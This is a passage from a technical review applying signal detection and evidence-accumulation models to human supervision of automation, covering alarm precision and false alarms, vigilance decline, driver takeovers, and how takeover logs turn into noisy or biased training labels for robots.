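One possible reason is that false alarms are easy to notice and so damage trust in the whole system, while a miss may go unnoticed. The tracking result could also occur because each false alarm interrupts the tracking task, even if people trust the alarm's silence as much as before. Measuring the criterion separately after alarms and after silence would help distinguish these explanations.

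Other results suggest the opposite. Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch for air traffic conflicts with an imperfect aid. The pilots did better when the aid made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each. Gérard and Manzey simulated a chemical plant and found that small differences in how far people could trust silence changed their behaviour sharply, while differences in how far they could trust alarms had less effect. Schuler combined data from many studies and found that compliance rose with the share of alarms that were correct (slope 0.74) and reliance rose with the share of silences that were correct (slope 0.89).

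False alarms reduce compliance, and they sometimes reduce reliance by more than the model warrants. They don't always make a system worse overall, because a designer who accepts more of them can usually reduce misses.

### Why an alarm for a rare failure is usually wrong

Alarm precision is the share of alarms that occur at real failures. In the running example, the alarm classifies 90% of decisions correctly, but its precision is only 32% (45 of 140 alarms). Precision falls further as failures become rarer. The next table uses the same alarm and supervisor, and a missed failure still counts as 19 times as bad as a needless takeover.

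| Failure rate | Correct alarms in 10,000 decisions | False alarms | Alarm precision | Best k after an alarm | Alarms that call for a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% | −0.10 | 68% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% | 0.73 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 995 | 4% | 1.08 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% | 1.88 | 3% |

As automation failures become rarer, so do correct alarms, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all of the automation's decisions were already sound. Even an alarm that detects 99% of failures and goes off on only 1% of sound decisions would be wrong about two times out of three if 0.5% of decisions were failures.

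The last column shows how often a supervisor using the best criterion would take over after an alarm. At a failure rate of 0.5%, they would look at the robot after each alarm and leave it alone 83% of the time. A log with many dismissed alarms is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Dismissing alarms without looking would be more worrying, because the alarms would then do no good.

Designers in safety-critical industries deliberately accept more false alarms by setting alarm thresholds very low, so as to miss as few critical events as possible. Wiczorek and Meyer describe this as a "fail-safe approach." A low threshold can be reasonable when a person reviews each alarm. Sorkin and Woods showed that the best threshold for an alarm alone is not the best for the alarm and operator together.

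For example, at a failure rate of 0.5%, the alarm in the running example would work best alone when set to give 64% hits and 1.4% false alarms. Paired with the supervisor, it would work better when set to give about 79% hits and 4% false alarms, because the supervisor can reject many of the false alarms. This lowers the expected loss from errors from 372 to 348 units per 10,000 decisions, although alarm precision falls from 19% to 9%. However, the calculation leaves out the supervisor's time, and the more lenient alarm goes off about two and a half times as often.

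### Ignored alarms

People who experience many false alarms respond to alarms more slowly and less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Schuler describes four experiments from 2014 in which Manzey and colleagues studied this effect with a simulated chemical plant. The alarm had a d' of about 1.1, and the researchers varied how often faults occurred so that alarm precision ranged from 10% to 90%.

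In the first experiment, participants could not check whether an alarm was correct, and many ignored alarms when precision was low. Ignoring them may have been sensible, because if 10% of alarms are correct and people have no other evidence, responding is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than nine times as much harm as a needless response. When participants could check each alarm in the second experiment, they ignored far fewer. This remained true when checking took more effort, but they began to ignore alarms again when their other task became more demanding.

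The cry-wolf effect depends on how easily a supervisor can check an alarm, as well as on how often the alarm has been wrong. A supervisor who can glance at a camera has a reason to respond even to an alarm that is usually wrong, while one who is busy or has no way to check may not. For alarms about rare failures, making checks quick may help more than modestly reducing false alarms.

People may also follow false alarms. In the mammography experiment described earlier, Kunar found that participants wrongly reported cancer more often on images where the computer had marked the wrong place than on images it had left unmarked. They made this error less often when they had to ask for the marks than when the marks appeared automatically.

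### The 70% threshold

Designers often cite a rule that an aid less than 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The rule comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who used 35 results from 20 studies to compare people's performance with and without a diagnostic aid. They fitted a line relating the aid's benefit to its reliability, and the line crossed zero at about 70%. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in benefit, so other causes explained much of the difference between results.

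Schuler points out that the review did not examine alarms and silences separately or consider whether people could check the alarms. Overall reliability combines the accuracy of alarms and silences into one figure. When failures occur in 5% of decisions, an alarm that never goes off is 95% reliable but useless. An alarm with 90% hits and 35% false alarms is only 66% reliable, but used optimally, it would reduce the supervisor's cost of errors in the running example from 301 to 221.

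How much an aid helps also depends on the person's own ability. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that a fairly weak aid can help someone who is equally weak but adds almost nothing for an expert. Any independent evidence has some value to a person who weighs it correctly, so the model has no reliability level below which an aid must do harm. Harm comes from giving the aid too much weight, or from the time and attention it takes up.

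The 70% figure is therefore best read as an average of how people used aids in those 20 studies. Designers should treat it as a reason to test an unreliable aid before installing it, with the actual operators and at the actual failure rate.

### How close people come to the best use of an aid

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's performance with seven possible strategies. Across three experiments, 113 participants judged whether an image contained more orange or more blue dots. They worked alone on some trials and on others with an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time. In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was.

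The aid raised d' by an average of 0.54. The table shows how much higher or lower it would have been under each strategy.

| Strategy | How the person uses the aid | Predicted d' minus observed d' |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, giving more weight to the better source | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages both sets of evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Best contingent criterion | Shifts the criterion by the best amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
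| Either one | Reports a signal if either the person or the aid detects one | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid on a random 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | −0.27 |

Most participants would have done better by copying the aid. Their performance was closest to the level expected from probability matching, which Bartlett and McCarley suggest designers can use to predict roughly how well an operator will do with an aid. But participants were probably not using that strategy, because it would have produced much larger criterion shifts than they made.

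On average, c was −0.54 after the aid reported a signal and 0.60 after it reported none, about half as far from zero as the best values of −1.19 and 1.19. This shortfall resembles the conservatism in the payoff experiments, and flat maxima may again be part of the reason. In the running example, a supervisor who shifts the criterion only half as far as is best after alarms and silences still gets about 80% of the saving.

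The same averages could also arise if a person ignored the aid on some trials and deferred to it completely on others. Bartlett and McCarley found that this "discrete deference" model fitted their data as well as a "sluggish" contingent criterion model, in which people shift their criterion too little. They preferred the sluggish model because the deference model fitted only if people differed enormously in how often they deferred.

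The two accounts have different consequences for safety. A supervisor with a sluggish criterion overrides the aid when their own evidence is strong, so they can still catch its worst mistakes, while one who defers at random will let some obvious mistakes through. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested both models in two experiments with easier and harder versions of a task. The best fit was a mixture in which people switch randomly between strategies from trial to trial. This suggests that people shift their criterion too little on some trials and ignore their own evidence on others.

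People tend to give good aids too little weight. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found that people fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest. The formula requires the largest criterion shifts in those conditions, so people who always shift only part of the way will lose the most. People also tend to give useless aids too much weight. Meyer and Kuchar report that people continued to respond to warnings that had no relation to the true state of the system.

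Changing how the aid presents its answer has not helped much. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people did no better when they saw the strength of the aid's evidence or when they earned points for correct answers. Bartlett later tried five formats, including confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and people used the aid inefficiently with all of them. McCarley (2020) reports in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* that pairs of people combine their judgements much more efficiently than a person and an aid do, so the difficulty may be partly specific to machines.

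Telling people about an aid's errors has had mixed results. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had 70 people look for mines in sonar images, half of which contained a mine. An aid with d' = 2 marked suspected mines. At one setting it had a false-alarm rate of 12% and missed 22% of mines, and at the other it had a false-alarm rate of 24% and missed 10%. Half the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each set of images.

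Participants who didn't know the rate reported mines more readily when the aid produced more false alarms, with c falling from 1.12 to 1.01. Those who knew it hardly changed their criterion (1.12 and 1.09) and trusted the aid more. The two groups did not differ in sensitivity, but people were less sensitive with the more lenient aid than in their second session without it.

The informed group's steady criterion was probably close to the right response. With the more lenient aid, people should require more evidence after both alarms and silence, but they also see more alarms, which lower the criterion. For someone with d' = 2 and equal costs, these effects nearly cancel, so the best overall c differs by only about 0.05 between the two settings. An overall c therefore can't show whether people adjusted their compliance and reliance correctly. In Schuler's experiments, where people could check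 the aid's answers, those who knew how likely its alarms and silences were to be correct adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience.

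## Watching continuously: accumulated evidence and falling vigilance

Most of the experiments on alarms and aids presented one case at a time, and people gave one answer to each. Someone watching a robot or an automated car can take over at any moment, and what they saw a few seconds ago is still relevant to what they should do now. To apply the basic model, an analyst has to divide this stream of observation into separate looks, and the results depend heavily on how long each look lasts.

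### Errors per hour

A supervisor who looks ten times a minute looks 600 times an hour. Even a needless-takeover rate of 1% per look would produce six needless takeovers an hour. At the running example's rate of 16%, the supervisor would interrupt automation that was working correctly about 95 times an hour.

The value of d' also depends on the length of the interval counted as one observation. In an example log, the operator takes over needlessly six times in an hour of sound operation and takes over at 84% of failures. The table shows how d' changes when an analyst divides that hour in three different ways, counting each failure as one case throughout.

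| Length of a look | Sound cases in the hour | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3,600 | 0.17% | 3.9 |
| 6 seconds | 600 | 1% | 3.3 |
| 1 minute | 60 | 10% | 2.3 |

The supervisor did the same things in all three rows. Using shorter looks produces more looks in which nothing happened, and each one counts as correct restraint.

A longer look also gives the supervisor more evidence. If the noise is independent from one moment to the next, d' grows with the square root of the viewing time, so a supervisor with d' = 2 after a six-second look would have d' = 0.8 after one second and 6.3 after a minute. Real sensitivity probably grows more slowly, because some of the noise persists. For example, a camera that can't show the robot's grip now probably won't show it ten seconds later either.

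It is safer to report the number of needless takeovers per hour of sound operation and the share of failures caught within a stated time, because neither depends on how the analyst divides continuous monitoring into separate looks. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from road data that drivers take over without being asked about once every four miles. At 60 mph that is 15 times an hour, or 2.5% of six-second looks. Some of those takeovers were presumably justified, so the needless rate must be lower.

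### Adding evidence up to a bound

A supervisor who judges each look separately throws away what the earlier looks showed. Accumulation models assume that people instead add up the evidence as it arrives and act when the total reaches a bound. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, give the usual equation:

dD = v dt + σ dW

D is the accumulated evidence, and v is the drift, the average rate at which D grows. The last term is random noise of size σ, which makes D fluctuate as it moves toward the bound. The models usually add a fixed "non-decision time" for seeing the scene and moving the hands.

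The drift relative to the noise corresponds to sensitivity. The more clearly the robot is failing, the faster the total rises above the noise. The distance from the starting point to the bound corresponds to the criterion. Someone who expects failures may start closer to the bound, and someone who dreads needless takeovers may set the bound higher. Bontje and colleagues point out that when only one action is possible, such as braking, response times can't show whether the starting point was raised or the bound was lowered, because both shorten the same distance.

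We can work out what a higher bound costs the supervisor in the running example, taking d' = 2 as the sensitivity of a six-second look. The evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which rises on average while the robot is failing and falls while it is sound. The total never drops below zero. Without that floor, an hour of good work would build up so much credit that the supervisor would ignore a new failure for a long time. If g is the gain in d'² per second (here 4/6) and h is the bound, then

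average time to catch a failure = (2/g) × (h − 1 + e^−h)

average time between needless takeovers = (2/g) × (e^h − h − 1)

The first formula grows roughly in proportion to h, and the second grows exponentially. Here 2/g is three seconds, so each extra three seconds of delay reduces needless takeovers by nearly two thirds. The table compares this supervisor with one who judges each six-second look separately and whose criterion gives the same number of needless takeovers.

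| Needless takeovers per hour | Bound h | Time to catch a failure, adding up evidence | Time to catch a failure, judging each look separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.0 | 9 s | 10 s |
| 6 | 5.3 | 13 s | 16 s |
| 1 | 7.1 | 18 s | 34 s |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 25 s | 107 s |

Adding up evidence makes little difference to a supervisor who takes over readily but a large difference to one who rarely does, because a single look almost never gives the second supervisor enough evidence to act. Sensitivity matters even more. A supervisor with d' = 1 per look who allowed one needless takeover an hour would need 57 seconds to catch a failure, compared with 18 seconds for the supervisor with d' = 2.

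The harm from a failure now also depends on how quickly the supervisor takes over. If a failing robot does its damage within ten seconds, a bound that allows one needless takeover an hour is useless, even if it looks sensible in the log. Reducing the average delay to ten seconds would mean accepting about 17 needless takeovers an hour, and the supervisor would still be too late for many failures.

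A person might also lower the bound as time runs out. Bontje and colleagues find mixed evidence for this. One research group first modelled drivers' overtaking decisions with a falling bound, then found that a fixed bound fitted the same data about as well.

The model needs a second bound when the person has to answer either way, for example by accepting or rejecting a plan. Evidence for one answer then moves the total up, and evidence for the other moves it down. Moving the starting point towards "reject" makes rejection more likely, as a more lenient criterion does in the basic model. Moving both bounds outward makes the person slower and more accurate without favouring either answer. "More cautious" can therefore mean readier to reject or slower to decide, and a study that measures only how often people reject will miss the second.

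### Drivers and takeovers

Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications that applied accumulation models to people driving, steering or crossing a road. Several found that accumulation predicted the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a threshold on what the person could see at that instant. In one steering study, the size of the error at which drivers corrected their course depended on how fast the error was growing, which accumulation predicts and a fixed threshold on the error does not. But a statistical regression fitted one set of braking times better than an accumulation model did, and in a study of pedestrians, a model with a simple perceptual threshold matched the data in more conditions. Of the 28 publications, 23 have at least one of the reviewers as an author. The review does not cover takeovers from automation.

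Zhong and colleagues applied such a model to takeovers that nobody had requested. In a driving simulator, 48 people followed another car through roadworks, first by hand and then with an aggressive and a conservative automated system. They could take control by pressing a button, and they earned a bonus for arriving safely in under three minutes. Drivers took over 34 times in 48 automated drives, about once every four minutes of driving, close to the road estimate. Many of these takeovers came as the cars were speeding up again after the lead car had slowed down.

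In Zhong and colleagues' model, evidence against the automation builds up from the difference between how it follows the lead car and how the same driver did so by hand, with an extra term for running late. A takeover means the driver has come to distrust the automation's style, so the driver's preference is the standard for failure. They use the model to design a car that drives more like its owner, which should reduce takeovers by reducing the evidence against it, without asking the driver to tolerate more.

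The fit also exposes a weakness of these models. The estimated drift and bound rose together, because a driver who gathers evidence quickly and needs a lot of it takes over at about the same time as one who gathers it slowly and needs little. The data barely constrained the starting point. With only 29 usable takeover times, one per drive, the model can reproduce when drivers took over but can't reliably distinguish late drivers who were slow to see the problem from those who were reluctant to act.

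*Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has more data for each person. In a simulator, 64 drivers each received eight takeover requests, signalled by a tone 150 metres before roadworks. Speed, lighting and the spacing of street lamps varied between trials. Half the drivers read that the system had needed two human interventions in 1,000 km of testing and half read that it had needed nine, though it behaved identically for both groups.

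The full model predicted takeover times with an average error of 0.076 seconds, compared with 0.251 seconds for a model that ignored all these factors. In the fitted model, experienced drivers have a higher bound than novices, which Sheng and colleagues interpret as greater caution. However, they decided in advance that experience would act on the bound, the driving scene on the drift and the system's reputation on the non-decision time. Making every factor act on the drift raised the error to 0.216 seconds, so assigning factors to different parameters does seem to help. But none of their eight models swapped the roles, for example by letting experience change the drift and speed change the bound. The claim that experience raises the bound is therefore more an assumption that fits the data well than a finding.

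A request also settles whether anything is wrong, the question that matters most here and one that drivers watching a silent system have to decide for themselves. Drivers who hear the tone know they have to take over, so their times measure how quickly they respond to an instruction.

### Advice as evidence

Accumulation models can also show how automated advice influences a person's decision. In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues had 24 people each make 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close together. They had eight seconds for each pair, and on half the trials they saw advice that was right 90% of the time.

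| Trials | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No advice | 89% |
| Correct advice | 94% |
| Wrong advice | 73% |

Overall accuracy with the aid works out to about 92%, only slightly better than copying it every time. If rejecting advice counts as a takeover, H is 73% and F is 6%, so d' is about 2.2 and c is about 0.5. The scoring penalized accepting wrong advice much more than rejecting correct advice, and the payoff formula gives a best c of about 0.3. People were therefore somewhat too reluctant to overrule the aid, although they knew only roughly how the scoring worked.

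Strickland and colleagues modelled each decision as a race between two accumulators, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". The first to reach its bound determines the answer. Advice could speed up the accumulator for the recommended answer or slow down the other one, and the fits indicated that it mainly did the second. This is a fairly safe way to use advice, because slowing one accumulator doesn't push the other to its bound, so people still needed evidence from the screen before they could answer. The slowing also explains why they took longer to respond when the advice was wrong.

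This safeguard seems to weaken as automation improves. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time on the same kind of task. People used the weaker aid mainly as an adviser, but they counted the stronger aid's answer directly as evidence for the recommended response, and did so more when they trusted the aid more. A supervisor who works this way already has some of the evidence needed to respond "accept" before examining the aircraft.

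People can set a higher bound without overriding more often. van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, showed 46 people X-rays with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice was right about 65% of the time and was labelled as coming from either an AI or other participants. People responded 90 milliseconds faster to the human advice but agreed with both sources about equally often. In the best-fitting model, they set higher bounds for AI advice and gathered evidence at the same rate for both. Their distrust of AI made them take longer but had little effect on what they decided. A second experiment, which attributed the human advice to expert radiologists, gave the same main results.

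### What had happened before people took over

If people add up evidence, their takeovers should depend on how the last few seconds went as well as on what the automation is doing now. *Q-OIL*, the simulated robot study mentioned earlier, tests this. Eight participants each supervised three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a reference system for each task and used it to estimate how close the robot was to success at every step. They could then compare two cues for a takeover, a poor action at that step and a lack of progress over the preceding steps.

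The robot's actions were about as good just before takeovers as at other times, but its progress differed much more. The best version of the progress cue flagged a step if the estimated prospects of success had fallen by more than 0.158, on a scale from 0 to 1, over the previous nine steps.

The published results give each cue's precision (the share of flagged steps at which people took over) and recall (the share of takeovers that it flagged), along with a base rate of 8.4%. For the progress cue, precision was 17.5% and recall was 60.6%. It therefore flagged 0.606 × 0.084 / 0.175, or 29%, of all steps. In the remaining 71%, the takeover rate was 4.6%. The same calculation works for the other cue.

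| Cue | Steps flagged | Takeover rate at flagged steps | Takeover rate at other steps | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 29% | 17.5% | 4.6% | 0.75 |
| Poor single action | 33% | 11.4% | 6.9% | 0.28 |

The last column is the difference between the z-scores of the two takeover rates, which is the formula for d' with the cue as the signal and the takeover as the response. The column measures how closely takeovers followed each cue. Because a stall is not always a failure, it does not measure how well participants detected failures. If we instead treat the cue as a detector of takeovers, the values are 0.91 and 0.34, so stalled progress has a much higher value either way.

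These figures are calculated from published averages. Consecutive steps share most of their nine-step history, so 200,000 steps contain much less information than 200,000 independent decisions would. The researchers also chose the progress cue's settings using the same kind of "held-out" data that they used to report its performance, so the reported performance may be too high. Participants were told to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so part of the result may only show that they followed instructions.

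"Stalled" is also slightly misleading, since the best threshold was a clear fall in the robot's prospects, not a plateau. Even then, people held back at more than four fifths of flagged steps. We would expect this if evidence had to build up to a bound, but people may also have been giving a learning robot time to recover. The results are strong evidence that people don't react only to the current action. They don't establish that people accumulate evidence, because a fixed nine-step window is a different rule from accumulation to a bound, and the researchers did not fit an accumulation model.

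### Why people catch less as a watch goes on

During the Second World War, radar operators seemed to miss more signals towards the end of a watch. Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in 1948 by having people watch a hand move around a blank clock face for two hours and report its occasional larger jumps. Detection fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It usually appears within about 15 minutes, mostly when the signal is faint.

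Researchers have long treated the decrement as a loss of sensitivity, but Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling hit rate alone can't show this. Researchers also need to know whether false alarms rose or fell, and many vigilance tasks produce almost none.

The next table shows how serious this is. In both rows, the hit rate drops from 84% to 70% during the watch. The last three columns give the expected number of needless takeovers in 500 sound cases.

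| F at the start | At the start | Later, if sensitivity fell | Later, if the criterion became stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 79 | 150 | 35 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.1 |

The two explanations are easy to tell apart when needless takeovers are frequent, but harder when they are rare. An analyst would then have to distinguish an expected count of two from an expected count of zero, and could easily reach the wrong conclusion from a single session.

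When false alarms were common enough to count, they usually fell along with hits, leaving d' about the same. This favours the criterion explanation, and people may be learning how rare the signals are. But in 1977 Raja Parasuraman and D. R. Davies found that sensitivity does fall when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with another held in memory. Later work put the threshold at about 24 events a minute. Deciding whether a robot is moving more slowly than usual requires that kind of comparison, so someone watching a busy robot could well lose sensitivity too.

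The remedy depends on the cause. In a 1965 experiment with 56 people, Jane Mackworth found that a strong dose of amphetamine reduced the decline over time without raising sensitivity, while feedback on performance did both. Adding artificial signals that resemble the real ones also reduces the decline, but it makes signals more common, so it may work partly by changing the criterion.

Skinner and Giesbrecht propose a better test. People watch a stream of images and respond only to the one in ten that lasts 1,120 milliseconds instead of 800. Performance drops within about three minutes, so experimenters could produce the decrement many times in one session. False alarms are rare in this task too, but experimenters could raise them by making long images more common or changing the rewards. Skinner and Giesbrecht report no results from the proposed test.

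As with separate decisions, supervisors may also be looking less often. If the supervisor in the accumulation example looks only half the time, evidence takes twice as long to build up. At a bound of 7.1, the average time to catch a failure rises from 18 to 37 seconds, and needless takeovers fall from one an hour to one every two hours. Raising the bound would also slow detection and reduce needless takeovers.

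In Anthropic's permission experiment, testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. To tell whether they had begun to need stronger evidence of danger before rejecting a command or had stopped reading the prompts, researchers would need to know what the testers looked at, for example from eye tracking or how long each prompt stayed open.

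## How detection errors become noise and bias in intervention data

A log of takeovers doesn't record why a supervisor held back, but developers who train a robot on it still need a rule for turning it into training signals. A common rule labels the robot's behavior "bad" where a supervisor took over and "acceptable" at every other step. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) come close to this rule in *RLIF*, a reinforcement-learning method that gives the robot's last action before a takeover a reward of −1 and other actions a reward of 0. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) defend the second half of the rule in *MILE*, reasoning that if a person chose not to step in, the robot's actions were already good enough.

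Under this rule, the supervisor's detection errors become errors in the labels. Random errors, called label noise, average out as the log grows, but systematic errors, called label bias, remain.

### Takeover precision and hidden failures

Takeover precision is the share of takeovers that occurred at real failures:

precision = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

For the rest of the log, the matching figure is the share of unmarked steps that hide a failure:

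hidden-failure share = p(1 − H) / (p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F))

In the running example, 1,000 decisions produce 193 takeovers, 42 of them at failures, so precision is 22%. The 807 decisions without a takeover include 8 failures, so about 1% of the "acceptable" labels are wrong, compared with nearly four in five of the "bad" labels.

A takeover, like an alarm, is evidence of failure, and it multiplies the odds of failure by H/F. Here H/F is 5.3, which raises the odds from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 3.6. When failures are rare, most takeovers occur when the automation has not failed, even with a good supervisor. The table shows four cases, all with d' = 2.

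| Failure rate | k | Takeovers in 10,000 decisions | Takeover precision | Failures missed | Unmarked steps that hide a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 1,928 | 22% | 16% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 2.47 (best for equal costs) | 223 | 71% | 68% | 3.5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 1,621 | 2.6% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 2.17 (best at this failure rate) | 169 | 13% | 57% | 0.3% |

If the robot improves tenfold and the supervisor keeps the old criterion, only about one takeover in 39 is justified. Moving to the new optimal criterion raises precision to 13%, which is still lower than before the robot improved. If a missed failure is 19 times as bad as a needless takeover, it makes sense to take over whenever the chance of failure exceeds 5%. A takeover right at that threshold is 95% likely to be needless, and its label doesn't record the difference in harm that made it sensible.

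A supervisor who treated misses and false alarms as equally harmful would produce much more reliable "bad" labels, 71% of which would be correct. Overall, 96% of their labels would be correct, compared with 84% at k = 1. But they would miss two thirds of the failures, and for an owner who considers a miss 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, their errors would do more than twice as much harm as those at k = 1.

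The best criterion for safety therefore need not be the best for labels, and the best one for labels depends on how they will be used. If takeovers should correlate as closely as possible with real failures, the best k in the running example is about 2, where the correlation is 0.49, compared with 0.38 at k = 1 and 0.46 at k = 2.47. Developers who ask supervisors to step in only when they are fairly sure will get better labels, up to a point, but there will be more damage during data collection.

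### Errors at a constant rate

The harm from label errors depends on which steps they affect. In the simplest case, the supervisor misses each failure with probability 1 − H and interrupts each sound step with probability F, whatever the robot is doing. Missed failures go unlabeled, and interrupted sound steps are wrongly labeled as failures. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, calls this class-conditional noise.

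Luo and colleagues built a simulated supervisor of this kind. When its own action would be better than the robot's by more than a set margin, it takes over with a fixed probability, such as 95%. Otherwise, it takes over with a probability of 5%. These rates give d' = 3.3 and c = 0, so it detects failures far better than the supervisor in the running example. If 5% of steps were failures, half of its takeovers would still be needless.

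Let q be the probability of failure given everything the robot's sensors recorded at a step. With constant error rates,

takeover rate = F + (H − F) × q

As long as H is greater than F, the takeover rate rises linearly with q. Given enough data, ranking situations by how often supervisors took over therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how often the robot fails. The errors only narrow the range of takeover rates, which in the running example goes from 16% for steps that are certainly sound to 84% for steps that are certainly failing.

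The errors can still move the point at which an agent treats an action as bad. Suppose it does so when a takeover is more likely than not. Natarajan and colleagues' result implies that the failure probability must then exceed

(0.5 − F) / (H − F)

| Supervisor's k (d' = 2) | Failure probability above which the agent treats an action as bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 69% |
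| 2 | 100% |

At k = 1 the two error rates are equal and the threshold stays at 50%. At k = 2 the supervisor catches only half of all failures, so the probability of a takeover never exceeds 50% and the agent treats nothing as bad. At k = 0 it treats nearly everything as bad. The individual errors are random, but the agent learns an exaggerated form of the supervisor's criterion. Developers who know H and F can correct this by moving the threshold or reweighting the labels. On one synthetic dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods were over 88% accurate with 40% of the labels corrupted.

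Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, describe the errors by two shares that correspond to those in the takeover log. Let a be the share of "bad" labels that are wrong, which is 1 minus takeover precision, and b the hidden-failure share. If a developer uses takeovers as the answer key for testing a failure detector, then

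measured AUC = (1 − a − b) × true AUC + (a + b)/2

where AUC is the area under the ROC curve. In the running example a is 0.78 and b is 0.01, so a perfect detector would score only 0.60, while guessing would score 0.50. A developer could easily conclude that the perfect detector hardly works. The better of two detectors would still score higher, though, so takeover labels can be good enough for choosing between them. The difference in scores is about a fifth of the true difference, and the developer needs correspondingly more data to see it.

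### Errors near the boundary

If error rates are constant, a supervisor is as likely to miss a robot knocking over a glass jar as one whose grip is slightly off. Korkmaz and Bıyık use a more realistic model, in which the probability of a takeover rises smoothly with how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot. They subtract a constant for the effort of taking over, which acts like a stricter criterion.

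On the evidence scale, this means replacing the two averages, 0 and 2, with a severity s that can take any value. The takeover probability is then Φ(s − k). For a supervisor with k = 1, it looks like this:

| Severity s | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover probability | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% | 98% |

Suppose the standard counts anything above s = 1 as a failure. Most errors then fall on borderline cases, and the more common label is correct on both sides of the boundary. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove two results for error rates that vary from case to case. If the chance of a wrong label is always below one half and doesn't depend on the true label, a method that learns to predict the noisy labels well enough will also predict the true ones. If errors are most common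 where the true answer is least certain, and a further technical condition holds, the noisy labels also preserve the ranking of cases.

They tested this on images of handwritten 6s and 7s, giving wrong labels more often to the digits that were harder to tell apart. With 30% of the training labels wrong, a standard method was 94% accurate on correctly labelled test images, and a method suited to this kind of noise was 96% accurate. With 45% wrong, the figures were 69% and 81%. Whether the noise is harmless with enough data therefore also depends on the learning method.

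Boundary errors bias the result when the supervisor's criterion differs from the standard. A supervisor with a criterion of k = 1.5 takes over in fewer than half of the failures with severity between 1 and 1.5, so an agent that goes by the more common label learns to treat these failures as acceptable. The takeover rates still rank cases correctly by severity, because the supervisor takes over more often in more severe cases.

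A second problem arises when the owner wants a threshold other than 50%. With a 19 to 1 cost ratio, the agent should avoid any action with more than a 5% chance of failure. Under Menon and colleagues' formula, those are the actions with a takeover rate above 5% plus nine tenths of the local error rate. The cutoff is therefore 6.8% where supervisors mislabel 2% of cases and 41% where they mislabel 40%. No single cutoff works for the whole log, and to set the right ones, developers need to know how often supervisors err in each kind of situation.

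### Criteria that depend on the situation

So far the supervisor has applied one criterion. Real supervisors have many reasons to change theirs, such as urgent work elsewhere or a long run without failures. Suppose one supervisor watches a robot at two benches. They are nervous at the bench beside a walkway and use k = 0 there, but they use k = 2 at the bench in a quiet corner. The robot fails in 5% of decisions at both benches.

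| | Walkway (k = 0) | Quiet corner (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers at failures | 98% | 50% |
| Takeovers at sound steps | 50% | 2.3% |
| Takeovers at all steps | 52% | 4.7% |
| Unmarked steps that hide a failure | 0.2% | 2.6% |

A sound step beside the walkway and a failing step in the corner have the same 50% chance of a takeover. With a longer log, we would only be more certain that the two rates are equal. More detail won't necessarily help either, because if a camera shows which bench the robot is at, the agent can learn the supervisor's habit more exactly. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* analyses an agent trained only to avoid takeovers, which minimises the average takeover probability over the states and actions it visits. Such an agent would do best to work in the corner, where takeovers are 11 times rarer but failures are just as common.

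Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, work out what errors like these cost. For two labels, they define the relative signal strength of a case as

(share of noisy labels that are "bad" − 0.5) / (true probability of "bad" − 0.5)

and set it to zero if the result is negative. The strength is zero wherever the noisy labels favour the wrong answer. If such cases make up a share ε of the total, no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible, however much data it has.

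When the labels favour the right answer only weakly, more data helps, but the method may need a lot of it. For a step that is certainly failing, the strength is 0.68 if the supervisor uses k = 1 and 0.16 if they use k = 1.8. In the worst case, reaching the same accuracy takes about 18 times as much data at the stricter criterion. Zhu and colleagues also prove that ignoring the noise is close to the best strategy in the worst case. Developers with biased takeover labels therefore can't count on a better algorithm to correct the bias, and need another source of information about which steps were failures.

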